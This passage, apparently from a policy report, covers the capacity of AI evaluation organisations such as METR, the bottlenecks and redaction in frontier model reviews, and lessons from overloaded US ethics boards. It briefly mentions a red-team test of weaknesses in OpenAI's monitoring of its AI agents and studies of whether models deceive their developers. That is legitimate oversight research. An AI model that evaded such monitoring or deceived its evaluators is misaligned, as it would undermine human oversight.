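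Other private evaluators are expanding too. Apollo Research (2026) said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it would struggle to meet growing demand as a nonprofit. It later announced a Washington office and hiring rounds for the second half of 2026, though some of those jobs are in policy.

Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Their size is a poor guide to how much frontier evaluation they could do, since testing a client's business software takes different skills from studying whether a new model would deceive its developer. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the leading companies, which may give the contractors a political advantage.

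Governments can hire quickly when they have the money. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that AISI grew from nothing to more than 100 staff in 18 months. Other governments may struggle to do the same, because public agencies often cannot match private salaries.

Universities could also supply evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the necessary technical skills. Giving them the extra training to work on audits part-time would be quicker than teaching someone from the beginning. In 2024, NTIA recommended a broader effort, with more training for students in statistics, computer science, engineering and possibly the social sciences. This effort would take years to produce experienced evaluators.

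Accreditation is a less certain way to increase the supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in specialisms such as biosecurity or alignment. This would give newcomers a clear route into the work and help companies recognise competent evaluators. But NTIA warned that strict or overly centralised credentials could restrict supply. As a sensible compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited jobs within an audit, such as technical analysis.

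California may give some evaluators an official role through SB 813, a bill that would create a framework for independent verification organisations (CSIS, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*). Official recognition could attract new firms, but each would still need qualified staff.

Legal protection could free up some evaluation capacity without training more auditors. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and Brundage and colleagues worry that the risk of a lawsuit could lead auditors to turn down the most dangerous systems. They recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

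### How long it takes to train a reviewer

Even with new funding, an evaluator needs time to recruit and train people who can lead a review. As a planning assumption, recruiting someone takes three to six months, vetting and access to confidential systems take two or three, and supervised work takes six to nine, for a total of 11 to 18 months. A researcher from an AI company may need much less time, as may a contractor who already knows the evaluator's systems. In 2026, for example, METR gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors.

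Growth also takes time away from existing evaluators. Suppose an organisation with 25 technical staff hires 25 more. For the first six months, the newcomers are half as productive as their colleagues, who each spend a fifth of their time supervising them. The newcomers contribute 6.25 person-years of work and supervision takes 2.5, for a net gain of 3.75, compared with 12.5 if the newcomers were fully productive and needed no supervision.

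On these assumptions, the money Anthropic and Accenture announced in September 2026 would produce few newly trained lead reviewers before late 2027. Faculty's existing specialists could start sooner. A capacity plan for 2027 should therefore rely mainly on people who already do this work and count new recruits as assistants for most of the year.

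## Which step holds up an AI evaluation

Hiring more evaluators produces more evaluations only if a shortage of evaluators limits the number. An evaluation also needs a contract, access to the model, suitable tests and a decision by the company on what the evaluator may publish. A delay in any of these can leave trained staff waiting. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a useful case because the dates, staffing and terms of access are public for several projects.

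### From contract to report

An evaluation of a frontier model goes through roughly eight steps. The figures in the table come from METR's work in 2026.

| Step | What it mainly uses | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and confidentiality terms | Calendar time; managers and lawyers on both sides | Seldom published |
| Access to the model and internal documents | Company staff time; calendar time | 10 business days with the model in one short test |
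| Building or adapting tests | Expert hours | 38 existing tasks could not find the limits of one new model |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | Expert hours; computing | Included in the same 10 days |
| Running long agent tasks | Computing; calendar time | Companies supply computing to METR |
| Expert grading | Expert hours | Seldom published |
| Company comment and redaction | Company staff time; calendar time | At most 14 days in one large study |
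| Report | Expert hours | About 100 pages in the same study |

The contract determines what the evaluator may see and publish. For a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR agreed to let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, in return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The agreed plan also included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

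Access takes the company's time as well as the evaluator's. An outsider who wants to repeat a company's own test may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concedes that this is often difficult. Repeating everything also takes a lot of time and computing, so assessors more commonly repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

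Evaluators can build tests before a model arrives, but they may learn only during the evaluation that the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Setting one by testing alone would have required additional hard tasks.

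A model may also perform far below its full ability if the evaluator gives it poor instructions or tools. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if the software that turns it into an agent is better, and that testing the complete agent remains expensive. An evaluator who runs out of time at this step will tend to underestimate the model.

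Long agent tasks mostly use computing and calendar time. Evaluators can run many at once, but adding staff does not shorten a task that takes an agent two days. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models). An evaluator without such an arrangement would need a budget for computing.

Software can often score a programming task, but open-ended work needs a qualified reader. In METR's Sunlight task, for example, an agent has to do research and write a report. If an expert needed half a day to judge each report, ten reports would take a full working week. Automated graders can take over part of this work.

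The company then checks the draft for errors and secrets, and the evaluator publishes what remains.

### The slowest step sets the pace

Over a year, a chain of steps can finish no more reviews than its slowest step can handle:

reviews finished per year = the lowest yearly capacity of any step

Suppose one AI company works with one evaluator. The company can host two outside teams at a time and each review takes 12 weeks, so it can host eight reviews in a year of 48 working weeks. The evaluator has 10 testers who spend half their time on reviews. Each review takes six person-months, so they could complete 10 a year. One team at the company redacts the reports. It spends two weeks on each, so it could clear 24 a year.

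| Situation | Access | Testing | Redaction | Reviews finished per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Evaluator doubles its testers | 8 | 20 | 24 | 8 |
| Company hosts a third team | 12 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Redaction takes eight weeks per report | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, the evaluator hires 10 people but completes no more reviews than before. Larger teams might finish each review sooner and start the next one earlier, but not if they spend most of the 12 weeks waiting for data. In the last row, the evaluator completes eight reviews and the company clears six, so the backlog of unpublished reports grows by two every year.

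Once the company hosts a third team, the number of testers becomes the limit instead, and hiring more of them does help. This matters now because evaluators have money to hire. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A funder who wants more reviews from that money should first ask how many evaluators the AI companies are prepared to host.

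A fixed release date creates a different problem, because all the steps must fit in the time before it. Suppose an evaluator expects to have a model for 10 working days before release and needs three to adapt its tests, four for agent runs, two for grading and one for writing. If access comes two days late, extra staff could speed up the grading but not the agent runs, so the evaluator would probably have to drop some tests.

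### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR had two projects at Anthropic in October 2026. In one, the team of six with employee-like access had just started work. Its members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. The other project, which had narrower access, produced the findings that METR published on 5 November.

That second project ran from 12 August to 29 October. Park Jeong-hwan (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a Korean summary of the study, reports that it had four lead authors and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. The total, 27.5 person-weeks or a little over six person-months, matches the assumption used above for a fuller review, although METR was studying a company's rate of progress rather than testing one model for one risk.

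The team could not browse Anthropic's systems. It had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. Even so, METR found the access better than it had expected and called it "unprecedented". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received:

- measurements from the initial training of models and from later training by reward
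- the computing power used in each area of training
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would score
- interviews with staff, of which there were about 15

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or receive access to them. METR's conclusions therefore depend on records and interviews.

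Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, which is 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

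METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI's share is harder to establish than the speed-up itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

The same access let METR check a report that Anthropic had already published. According to Brinsa, the public version, from August, described the gain from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The confidential version that METR read stated this less firmly and included the line "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

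The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

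### A ten-day test before release

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 was much smaller. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for 10 business days, with its reasoning visible (METR, 2026). Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

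METR ran only a few tests of its own, including Sunlight and a contest in speeding up the training of a small language model. It based the assessment mainly on Anthropic's information and on what it already knew about earlier models. This was a sensible way to use 10 days, particularly as METR had failed to find the limits of Mythos 5 with its hardest tasks three months earlier. But it means an error in Anthropic's scores could have carried over into METR's conclusion.

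With 10 more testers, METR could have run and graded more tasks on Mythos 5.1, provided it had tasks hard enough to be informative. In the longer study, 10 more people could have analysed the data faster, but they could not have restored the check on computing power or made Anthropic grant the requests it refused.

METR's list of updates omits the tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. With those included, METR is known to have tested four models in 2026 instead of two, down about two-thirds from at least 12 in 2025. The short format shows that a planner can get more tests from the same staff by accepting more of the company's own evidence.

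### Delay and lost evidence

METR gave Anthropic its full report on 22 October and published the redacted summary 14 days later. The project took 85 days from start to publication, so redaction and final editing took about a sixth of the time.

The public waited longer. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR delivered its full assessment 69 days later, and the findings came out 14 days after that. People outside Anthropic learned on 5 November that the company might have crossed its warning threshold 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

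Most of that delay came before redaction. The 69 days include analysis and waiting for data, so we can't tell from them whether a bigger team would have finished sooner. Evaluators could find out by recording when they ask for each item and when they receive it.

Other projects had longer gaps between the work and the publication:

- For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed four companies' systems between 16 February and 16 March. It published on 19 May, 64 days later, once the companies had approved the non-public evidence.
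- A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. They tested the system as it stood up to 21 July, and METR published the results on 22 October.

Some of this delay may be worthwhile. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, and publishing before the fixes could have helped someone exploit them. Company comments can also lead to better evidence. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the changes.

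In the acceleration study, redaction weakened the evidence more than it delayed the work. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz's reading, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind this.

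Redaction does not always do so much harm. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The Frontier Risk Report also states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

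The subject of the study probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator that runs its own tasks on a model can usually publish the results without revealing how the company built the model. A study of why a company is improving its models so quickly has to use the company's research methods as evidence, and the company wants to hide those methods most. Planners should expect heavier redaction in such studies and negotiate early over what the evaluator can publish instead, such as ranges or rounded figures.

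### People, documents and company secrets

Chiodo, who wants audit teams to match development teams role for role, says that auditors need people more than documents. METR's interviews partly support him, because they produced two explanations for the speed-up that a chart of benchmark scores would not have revealed. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason.

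People are less reliable when they estimate the size of an effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had sped up about twofold. The two figures can differ because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. Auditors therefore need records to measure the size of a change, though they still need people to explain it.

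Interviews also take little of the company's time. Fifteen two-hour interviews would take 30 hours of staff time in a study that lasted 11 weeks. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because a researcher who talks freely may reveal more than a document that lawyers have checked.

AI companies say they limit access to protect security and trade secrets. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing and training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's study harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

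This is a serious argument in a study of acceleration, because a rival that copied the methods could add to the risk METR was measuring. But it is mainly a reason not to publish the details, since evaluators can see them under a confidentiality agreement, as METR did. The commercial motive also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a redaction protects the public or only the company.

Security is a better reason to limit what evaluators can see, since every organisation that holds a secret is another target. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, but METR (2026) called it a near-miss and spent more on security afterwards.

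Keeping the data on the company's own equipment reduces this risk, and METR used Anthropic's computers for the acceleration study. The six-person team can also look things up without requesting each item, which should shorten the access step, though embedding may affect the team's independence.

Embedded evaluators still face the limit on publication. Anthropic says it cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The public could therefore get the results sooner but still be unable to check them.

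One remedy is to give the full findings to someone outside the company's management who can act on them, as Transluce does with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in METR's study as necessary to get a report at all, but he backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A government agency with a standing right to read such reports would get them faster than Congress could by subpoena, but it would need staff who could understand them.

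## What overload did to ethics boards

US ethics boards ran short of reviewers in the 1990s but kept approving studies. Federal investigators recorded what the boards stopped doing to keep up, so planners can see which parts of a review suffer when reviewers have too much work.

### The 1998 inspection

In June 1998 the US health department's Inspector General published *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*. The investigators gathered information from representatives of about 75 boards, visited six academic health centres, attended board meetings and went along on FDA inspections. They wanted a picture of the whole system, so they did not audit any board or re-examine any study. Their main workload figures come from the centres they visited, which were among the country's most heavily funded.

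Initial reviews at those centres had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years, and some centres were reviewing more than 2,000 protocols. Staffing and budgets had stayed the same at many boards. A board with the average increase and no added staff would have about 30 percent less staff time for each review. Members, who were volunteers, also had less time because their hospitals wanted them to spend more hours treating paying patients. Small boards had fewer protocols, but several told the investigators that one person coordinated everything.

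At the sites visited, a recent meeting typically lasted about two and a half hours and included:

- 18 initial reviews
- 9 expedited reviews
- 43 amendments to approved protocols
- 21 reports of adverse events, meaning harm to participants

That makes 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 1.6 minutes each.

The average is misleading because the items differ so much. Most amendments, for example, are minor. If a board spent five minutes on each of the 18 initial reviews, it would have 49 seconds left for each of the other 73 items.

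The average also leaves out work done before the meeting. For *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (1998), Bell, Whiton and Connelly surveyed more than 2,000 researchers, board members and staff, a sample representing 491 boards. The last two rows below are calculated from the percentages they published. Many respondents estimated their hours.

| | Busiest tenth of boards | Least busy tenth |
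|---|---|---|
| Meeting time per full-board initial review | 3 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Total working time per initial review of any kind | 7.1 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Part supplied by chairs, members and administrators | 3.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Part supplied by support staff | 3.5 hours | 1 hour |

Meeting time differed sevenfold, but total working time differed only about twofold, so meeting time alone understates the attention a study received at a busy board. The busiest boards had moved much of the work to support staff. This may be efficient, since staff can catch missing forms and obvious errors, but staff do not vote on whether the risk to participants is acceptable.

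Bell and colleagues concluded that the system gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost and needed no major changes. Nearly all chairs and members agreed that their board protected participants, as did 83 percent of researchers. The Inspector General, reporting in the same month, put less weight on such opinions. When the investigators asked officials why they thought their boards were successful, the officials almost always cited a lack of serious problems or complaints. The Inspector General's doubt seems justified, because a board that seldom looks for problems will hear of few.

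### What gave way

The inspection shows that boards dealt with new studies first and gave follow-up whatever time remained. Because it describes the boards at one point in time, it cannot establish the exact order in which they cut back.

Even new studies got less discussion. Many boards assigned a few members to read each protocol and summarise it for the rest. On some boards, the other members said little or nothing unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. A full board includes scientists and non-scientists so that members can catch what others miss, but much of that benefit is lost if most of them rely on a summary.

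Continuing review suffered more. At one meeting, the investigators watched a board approve several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. A member of another board said he read the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had.

Boards also received adverse-event reports from every site of large trials, in one case about 200 a month. According to the Inspector General's companion report on continuing review (1998), these adverse-event reports seldom included the number of patients in the trial, so board members could not tell whether a given number of injuries was alarming. One official counted 53 such reports across two meetings, none of which had led to any change.

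Boards rarely visited research sites. Officials at all six centres said they had seldom done so in the past year, and five of the 11 independent boards interviewed had no routine policy on visits. An earlier inquiry into medical device trials found reason for concern at 11 of 20 sites. In one case, researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. In another, a project continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it. A board that relies on researchers' own reports would struggle to detect either problem.

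Many boards also lacked members who could judge research in new fields such as gene testing, and hiring consultants cost money and slowed reviews further. A 1995 survey of 172 university boards found that a quarter gave their members no training and most of the rest gave less than four hours.

Some of these problems had causes other than overload, and more staff would not have solved them. In a separate document on boards with few cases, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that these boards also did little continuing review and that many experts doubted their expertise. Some experts thought that a board with very few protocols never develops a sense of how risky one is compared with another. Many board officials also disliked policing their colleagues, and the expert committees that monitored large trials rarely sent boards their findings.

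The Inspector General said the inspection neither documented nor suggested widespread harm to participants. Two professional associations still called some of the wording alarmist and broader than the methods justified, while the consumer group Public Citizen thought the investigators should have gone further. There is good evidence that boards were checking less thoroughly than the rules intended, but it does not show how many people were hurt as a result.

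### The shutdown at Johns Hopkins

Three years later, a volunteer's death led regulators to examine the boards at Johns Hopkins University. Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old laboratory technician there, died on 2 June 2001 after inhaling a chemical called hexamethonium in a study of how healthy lungs defend against irritants. *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (Bor, 2002) reports that the doctors had failed to find accounts, readily available online, of fatal reactions to the chemical a generation earlier.

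On 19 July the federal Office for Human Research Protections (2001) suspended all federally supported research on people at the School of Medicine and six related institutions. Researchers could not enrol anyone new, and could continue with existing participants only where that was in the participants' interests. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002) reported about 2,400 suspended protocols.

The regulators had spent three days on site. They read more than 60 protocol files, interviewed 21 board members and listened to recordings of two meetings. Their findings resembled those of 1998 but were more severe:

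- Boards did not individually present or discuss most new protocols at a full meeting, even when the rules required it.
- Nearly all continuing reviews had the same defect.
- The School of Medicine's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.
- Boards sent approval letters before checking that researchers had made the required changes.

At Johns Hopkins, a smaller group of board members did most of the reviewing in advance. The FDA (2001), which inspected the School of Medicine's board separately, found that the full board then approved multiple studies in a single vote. Hopkins argued that the smaller group was sorting out the issues for the full board to deal with. The Office for Human Research Protections rejected this argument in its letter of 22 July 2001. The office did not object to such groups in principle, but found that at Hopkins they had replaced full review for most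 projects. It had not been able to tell this from the university's written policies.

The regulators wrote that many of the problems "may be indicative of IRBs overburdened by the large volume of research". They thought the School of Medicine needed more boards than the two it had, and more staff to support them.

The case is evidence that overloaded boards can stop doing full reviews without outsiders noticing, and that correcting this later can be very disruptive. It is weaker evidence that overload killed Ellen Roche. The comment about overload concerned the School of Medicine's two boards, but a third board, at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, had approved her study. The Bayview board also failed to discuss the study at a full meeting, but its more basic mistake was to approve the chemical without adequate evidence that it was safe.

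### Clearing the backlog

The regulators let some research resume after three days. A study could restart if it qualified for expedited review and a board had properly approved it, or if a full board had demonstrably reviewed it within the past year. The rest had to wait for a full board meeting. Since the boards had skipped full review for most protocols, they now had to do much of a year's work at once.

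They met on at least eight of the 11 days from 21 to 31 July, and some of the new reviews were poor. The Office for Human Research Protections' letter of 3 October 2001 lists examples from the School of Medicine:

- A board approved cancer trials with no oncologist present, although the chair said he wished they had one.
- A member thought a consent form was inaccurate but preferred to fix it later so as not to delay the study.
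- A researcher who did not belong to the board added a protocol to the end of the agenda and presented it himself. The board approved it, apparently without any member having seen the documents.

The regulators praised the quality of Bayview's new reviews, so haste did not ruin all of the work. But a sudden demand for thorough reviews had led to more hurried ones. A government that suddenly required deeper AI evaluations could cause the same problem unless evaluators had time to hire more staff first.

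Hopkins added capacity before the Office for Human Research Protections (2002) lifted its restrictions on 23 August 2002, 13 months after the suspension. The School of Medicine went from two boards to four, not counting the one at Bayview, appointed a vice dean for clinical investigation, hired more staff and set up groups for regulatory affairs and technical support. According to Bor, the boards were still working through the backlog in April 2002 and expected to finish by summer.

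Meeting time appears to have grown much more than the number of boards. The 21 meetings, 18 of which lacked minutes, took place over about 41 weeks, so the School of Medicine's two boards together met roughly once a fortnight. Taylor, Currie and Kass (2008), in *A Study to Evaluate the Effect of Investigator Attendance on the Efficiency*, describe four boards at the Hopkins medical institutions that each met weekly for two to three hours. The 125 protocols they sampled, submitted between 2002 and 2005, took a median of 64 days to approve and went to an average of 1.8 meetings. They had no figures from before the suspension, so their study cannot show whether the extra boards made approval faster.

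The number of protocols per board also fell. Divided equally among the three boards, the 2,400 suspended protocols would have been 800 each, not counting studies without federal money. In a 2003 grant application, Johns Hopkins University reported eight boards for about 3,500 protocols, or around 440 each. The comparison is rough because the totals cover different parts of the university.

Regulators had asked Duke Health to form an additional board to handle its growing workload. After Duke's research was suspended, Emory University examined its own procedures and went from two committees to four, each meeting monthly. Emory did this before regulators forced it to, when expanding is much easier.

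### Workload and approval times in California

The boards of 1998 kept up by reviewing less thoroughly. Overload can also cause delays. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials that five University of California campuses received and approved during 2014.

Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more staff held a professional certificate. Boards that met more often tended to be quicker. Accreditation of the whole programme was not associated with faster approval.

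Extra reviews by other committees, such as those for biological safety or billing, were strongly associated with delay. At three campuses, 15 percent of trials needed three or more extra reviews, and the median time to approval was 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. The same gap appeared among large multi-site trials of similar type, so the campuses were probably interpreting their policies differently.

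Three of the 15 committees handled 30 percent of the trials but accounted for 82 percent of the unusually long committee reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the others. Because the problem was concentrated in these three committees, adding staff to all 15 would have been a poor way to fix it.

The evidence on staffing is limited because that analysis used only the 205 large multi-site trials out of the 807, and five campuses provide only five staffing levels to compare. A campus with more staff per protocol may also differ in other ways. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to find the best ratio of staff to protocols, so a planner cannot take one from their results.

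The researchers report that the median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, and they attribute the fall to the monthly feedback that boards received. The study's design may explain part of the fall. It counted only trials approved by the end of December, so a trial with a slow review was more likely to be left out if it was submitted in September than in January.

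Speed is also a poor measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, because a delay may mean that a board is getting a bad protocol corrected. A board can also approve studies quickly by not discussing them, as happened at Hopkins before 2001.

### Signs of overload

AI evaluators can rarely delay a release, so the most useful warning signs come from the work that overloaded ethics boards stopped doing. The AI counterparts below are inferences from the ethics-board evidence.

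| Sign at an ethics board | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The board reviews new studies but rushes annual reviews | Evaluators do the first tests and drop the follow-up after updates |
| One member reads the protocol and the rest approve it | One person reaches the conclusion and no colleague examines the evidence |
| Members rely on researchers' reports and never visit | Evaluators rely on the company's scores and run few tests themselves |
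| Adverse-event reports pile up and change nothing | Incident reports arrive and nobody looks for patterns |
| The board approves cancer trials without an oncologist | A team assesses biological risk without a biologist |
| New members get a few hours of training | New recruits lead reviews before finishing supervised work |
| Minutes are months late | Evaluators do not record test settings or reasons until long afterwards |
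| Approval goes out before anyone checks the changes | Evaluators accept a fix to a safeguard without testing it again |

Dropped follow-up is probably the sign of overload that is easiest to measure and easiest to miss. In the middle case for demand, 80 first reviews and 80 repeat reviews are due each year. If evaluators can finish 120 and always do first reviews first, they will complete all 80 of those but only half of the repeats. Anyone who counts only first reviews will see no shortage, so a planner should ask how many repeat reviews were due and how many were finished.

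The other signs are harder to interpret. Relying on a company's own information, as METR did in its 10-day test of Claude Mythos 5.1, can be a reasonable choice. It would be more worrying if an evaluator dropped tests it had planned to run because it lacked staff. Planners can tell these cases apart by having evaluators list their planned tests before each review and report which ones they dropped and why.

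They should also compare the signs with each evaluator's workload. If follow-up and internal checking decline as workload rises, overload is the likely cause, and more staff or fewer reviews should help. If an evaluator with few cases has the same problems, it may lack experience, as the low-volume ethics boards did, and reducing its workload could make them worse.

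## Saving reviewer time by sorting cases and automating tests

Hiring and training a reviewer can take more than a year, so a planner with too many cases also needs ways to reduce the time reviewers spend on them. Ethics offices do this mainly by sorting studies into full-board, expedited and exempt review. AI evaluators can sort models in a similar way and use software to run and grade many of their tests.

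### What sorting saves an ethics office

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers 122 new submissions that the university's Medical Campus decided in the third quarter of 2026.

| Route | Submissions | Share | Median days to decision | Days within which 75% had a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 7% | 22 | 41 |
| Expedited | 32 | 26% | 5 | 11 |
| Exempt | 81 | 66% | 7 | 17 |

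Only nine of the 122 submissions, about 7 percent, needed a full board. In the 1998 federal inspection, a board considered 18 new studies at a typical meeting. At that pace, which was already too fast, reviewing all 122 would have taken nearly seven meetings, and reviewing only the nine would have taken half of one.

Exempt studies still took a week, though none of that time was spent waiting for researchers to make changes. Someone in the office had to confirm that each study was exempt, and the file probably waited its turn. A light category therefore saves board members' time but doesn't eliminate the queue.

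Sorting matters even more for changes to approved studies. Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* records 4,991 proposed modifications, more than four for every new study. The hospital system approved 3,944 modifications by expedited review, in a median of 7 days, and 305 by full board review, in a median of 43 days. Without expedited review, its full boards would have had about 14 times as many modifications to approve.

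A study can also end up in the wrong category. PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, describes an office that reviewed exempt studies at short in-person appointments. Researchers classified their own studies when they booked, and those who wrongly chose "exempt" sometimes had not left enough time for the longer review they needed. Review times can vary even among correctly sorted cases. UC San Diego (2024) told its researchers that about 20 percent of expedited submissions might take longer, for example because a study involved deception or adults unable to consent.

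### Real-Time IRB

The Medical College of Wisconsin tried to speed up reviews of studies that did need a full board. In its "Real-Time IRB" trial, researchers attended the board's meeting, answered questions and revised their documents there, so that the board could approve the study before the meeting ended. The time from submission to approval fell by 40 percent.

Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* gives the example of an application that lists 30 participants when the consent form lists 40. Correcting that mistake used to take a week or two, but with the real-time process a researcher could fix it at a computer across the room. The article reports that turnaround fell from 70.6 days to 20, a larger fall than 40 percent, perhaps because it compared different periods or groups of studies.

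If each correction used to take a week or two, quicker corrections cannot explain all of a 50-day fall. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* suggests two other causes. The college planned to put these studies before a committee within 14 to 20 days of submission, which moved them up the queue. Researchers also nominated themselves, and they qualified only if boards had approved at least three of their recent protocols at the first meeting, with or without modifications. These experienced teams would probably have been faster than average anyway.

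The process also takes more staff effort. An extra employee has to guide the research team, meetings run three to ten minutes longer, and the board handles only one such study per meeting. The Medical College of Wisconsin still offers it, but its *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026) limits the process to full-board studies that are a departmental priority.

AI evaluators could use the same idea for redaction. A company representative with authority to approve the wording could go through a draft report with the evaluators in one sitting. That would help an evaluator working towards a release date, but it would not ease a shortage of evaluators.

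### Four levels of assurance

Ethics offices sort studies by risk, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how deeply auditors look and how much confidence others can place in the result. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
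| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across departments | Months | Based mostly on direct evidence, but only for the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Very likely correct, barring sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
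| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but poor tools or instructions could have hidden that ability. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but it could still miss a hidden training run.

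Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Beyond these recommendations, they don't settle how to assign the levels. Unlike ethics review, their scheme has no exempt category for frontier models.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2, because qualified people and access to the companies are scarcer. Annual audits of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost at least $6 million a year in total, a small fraction of the average of $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest.

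### Sorting by capability and by change

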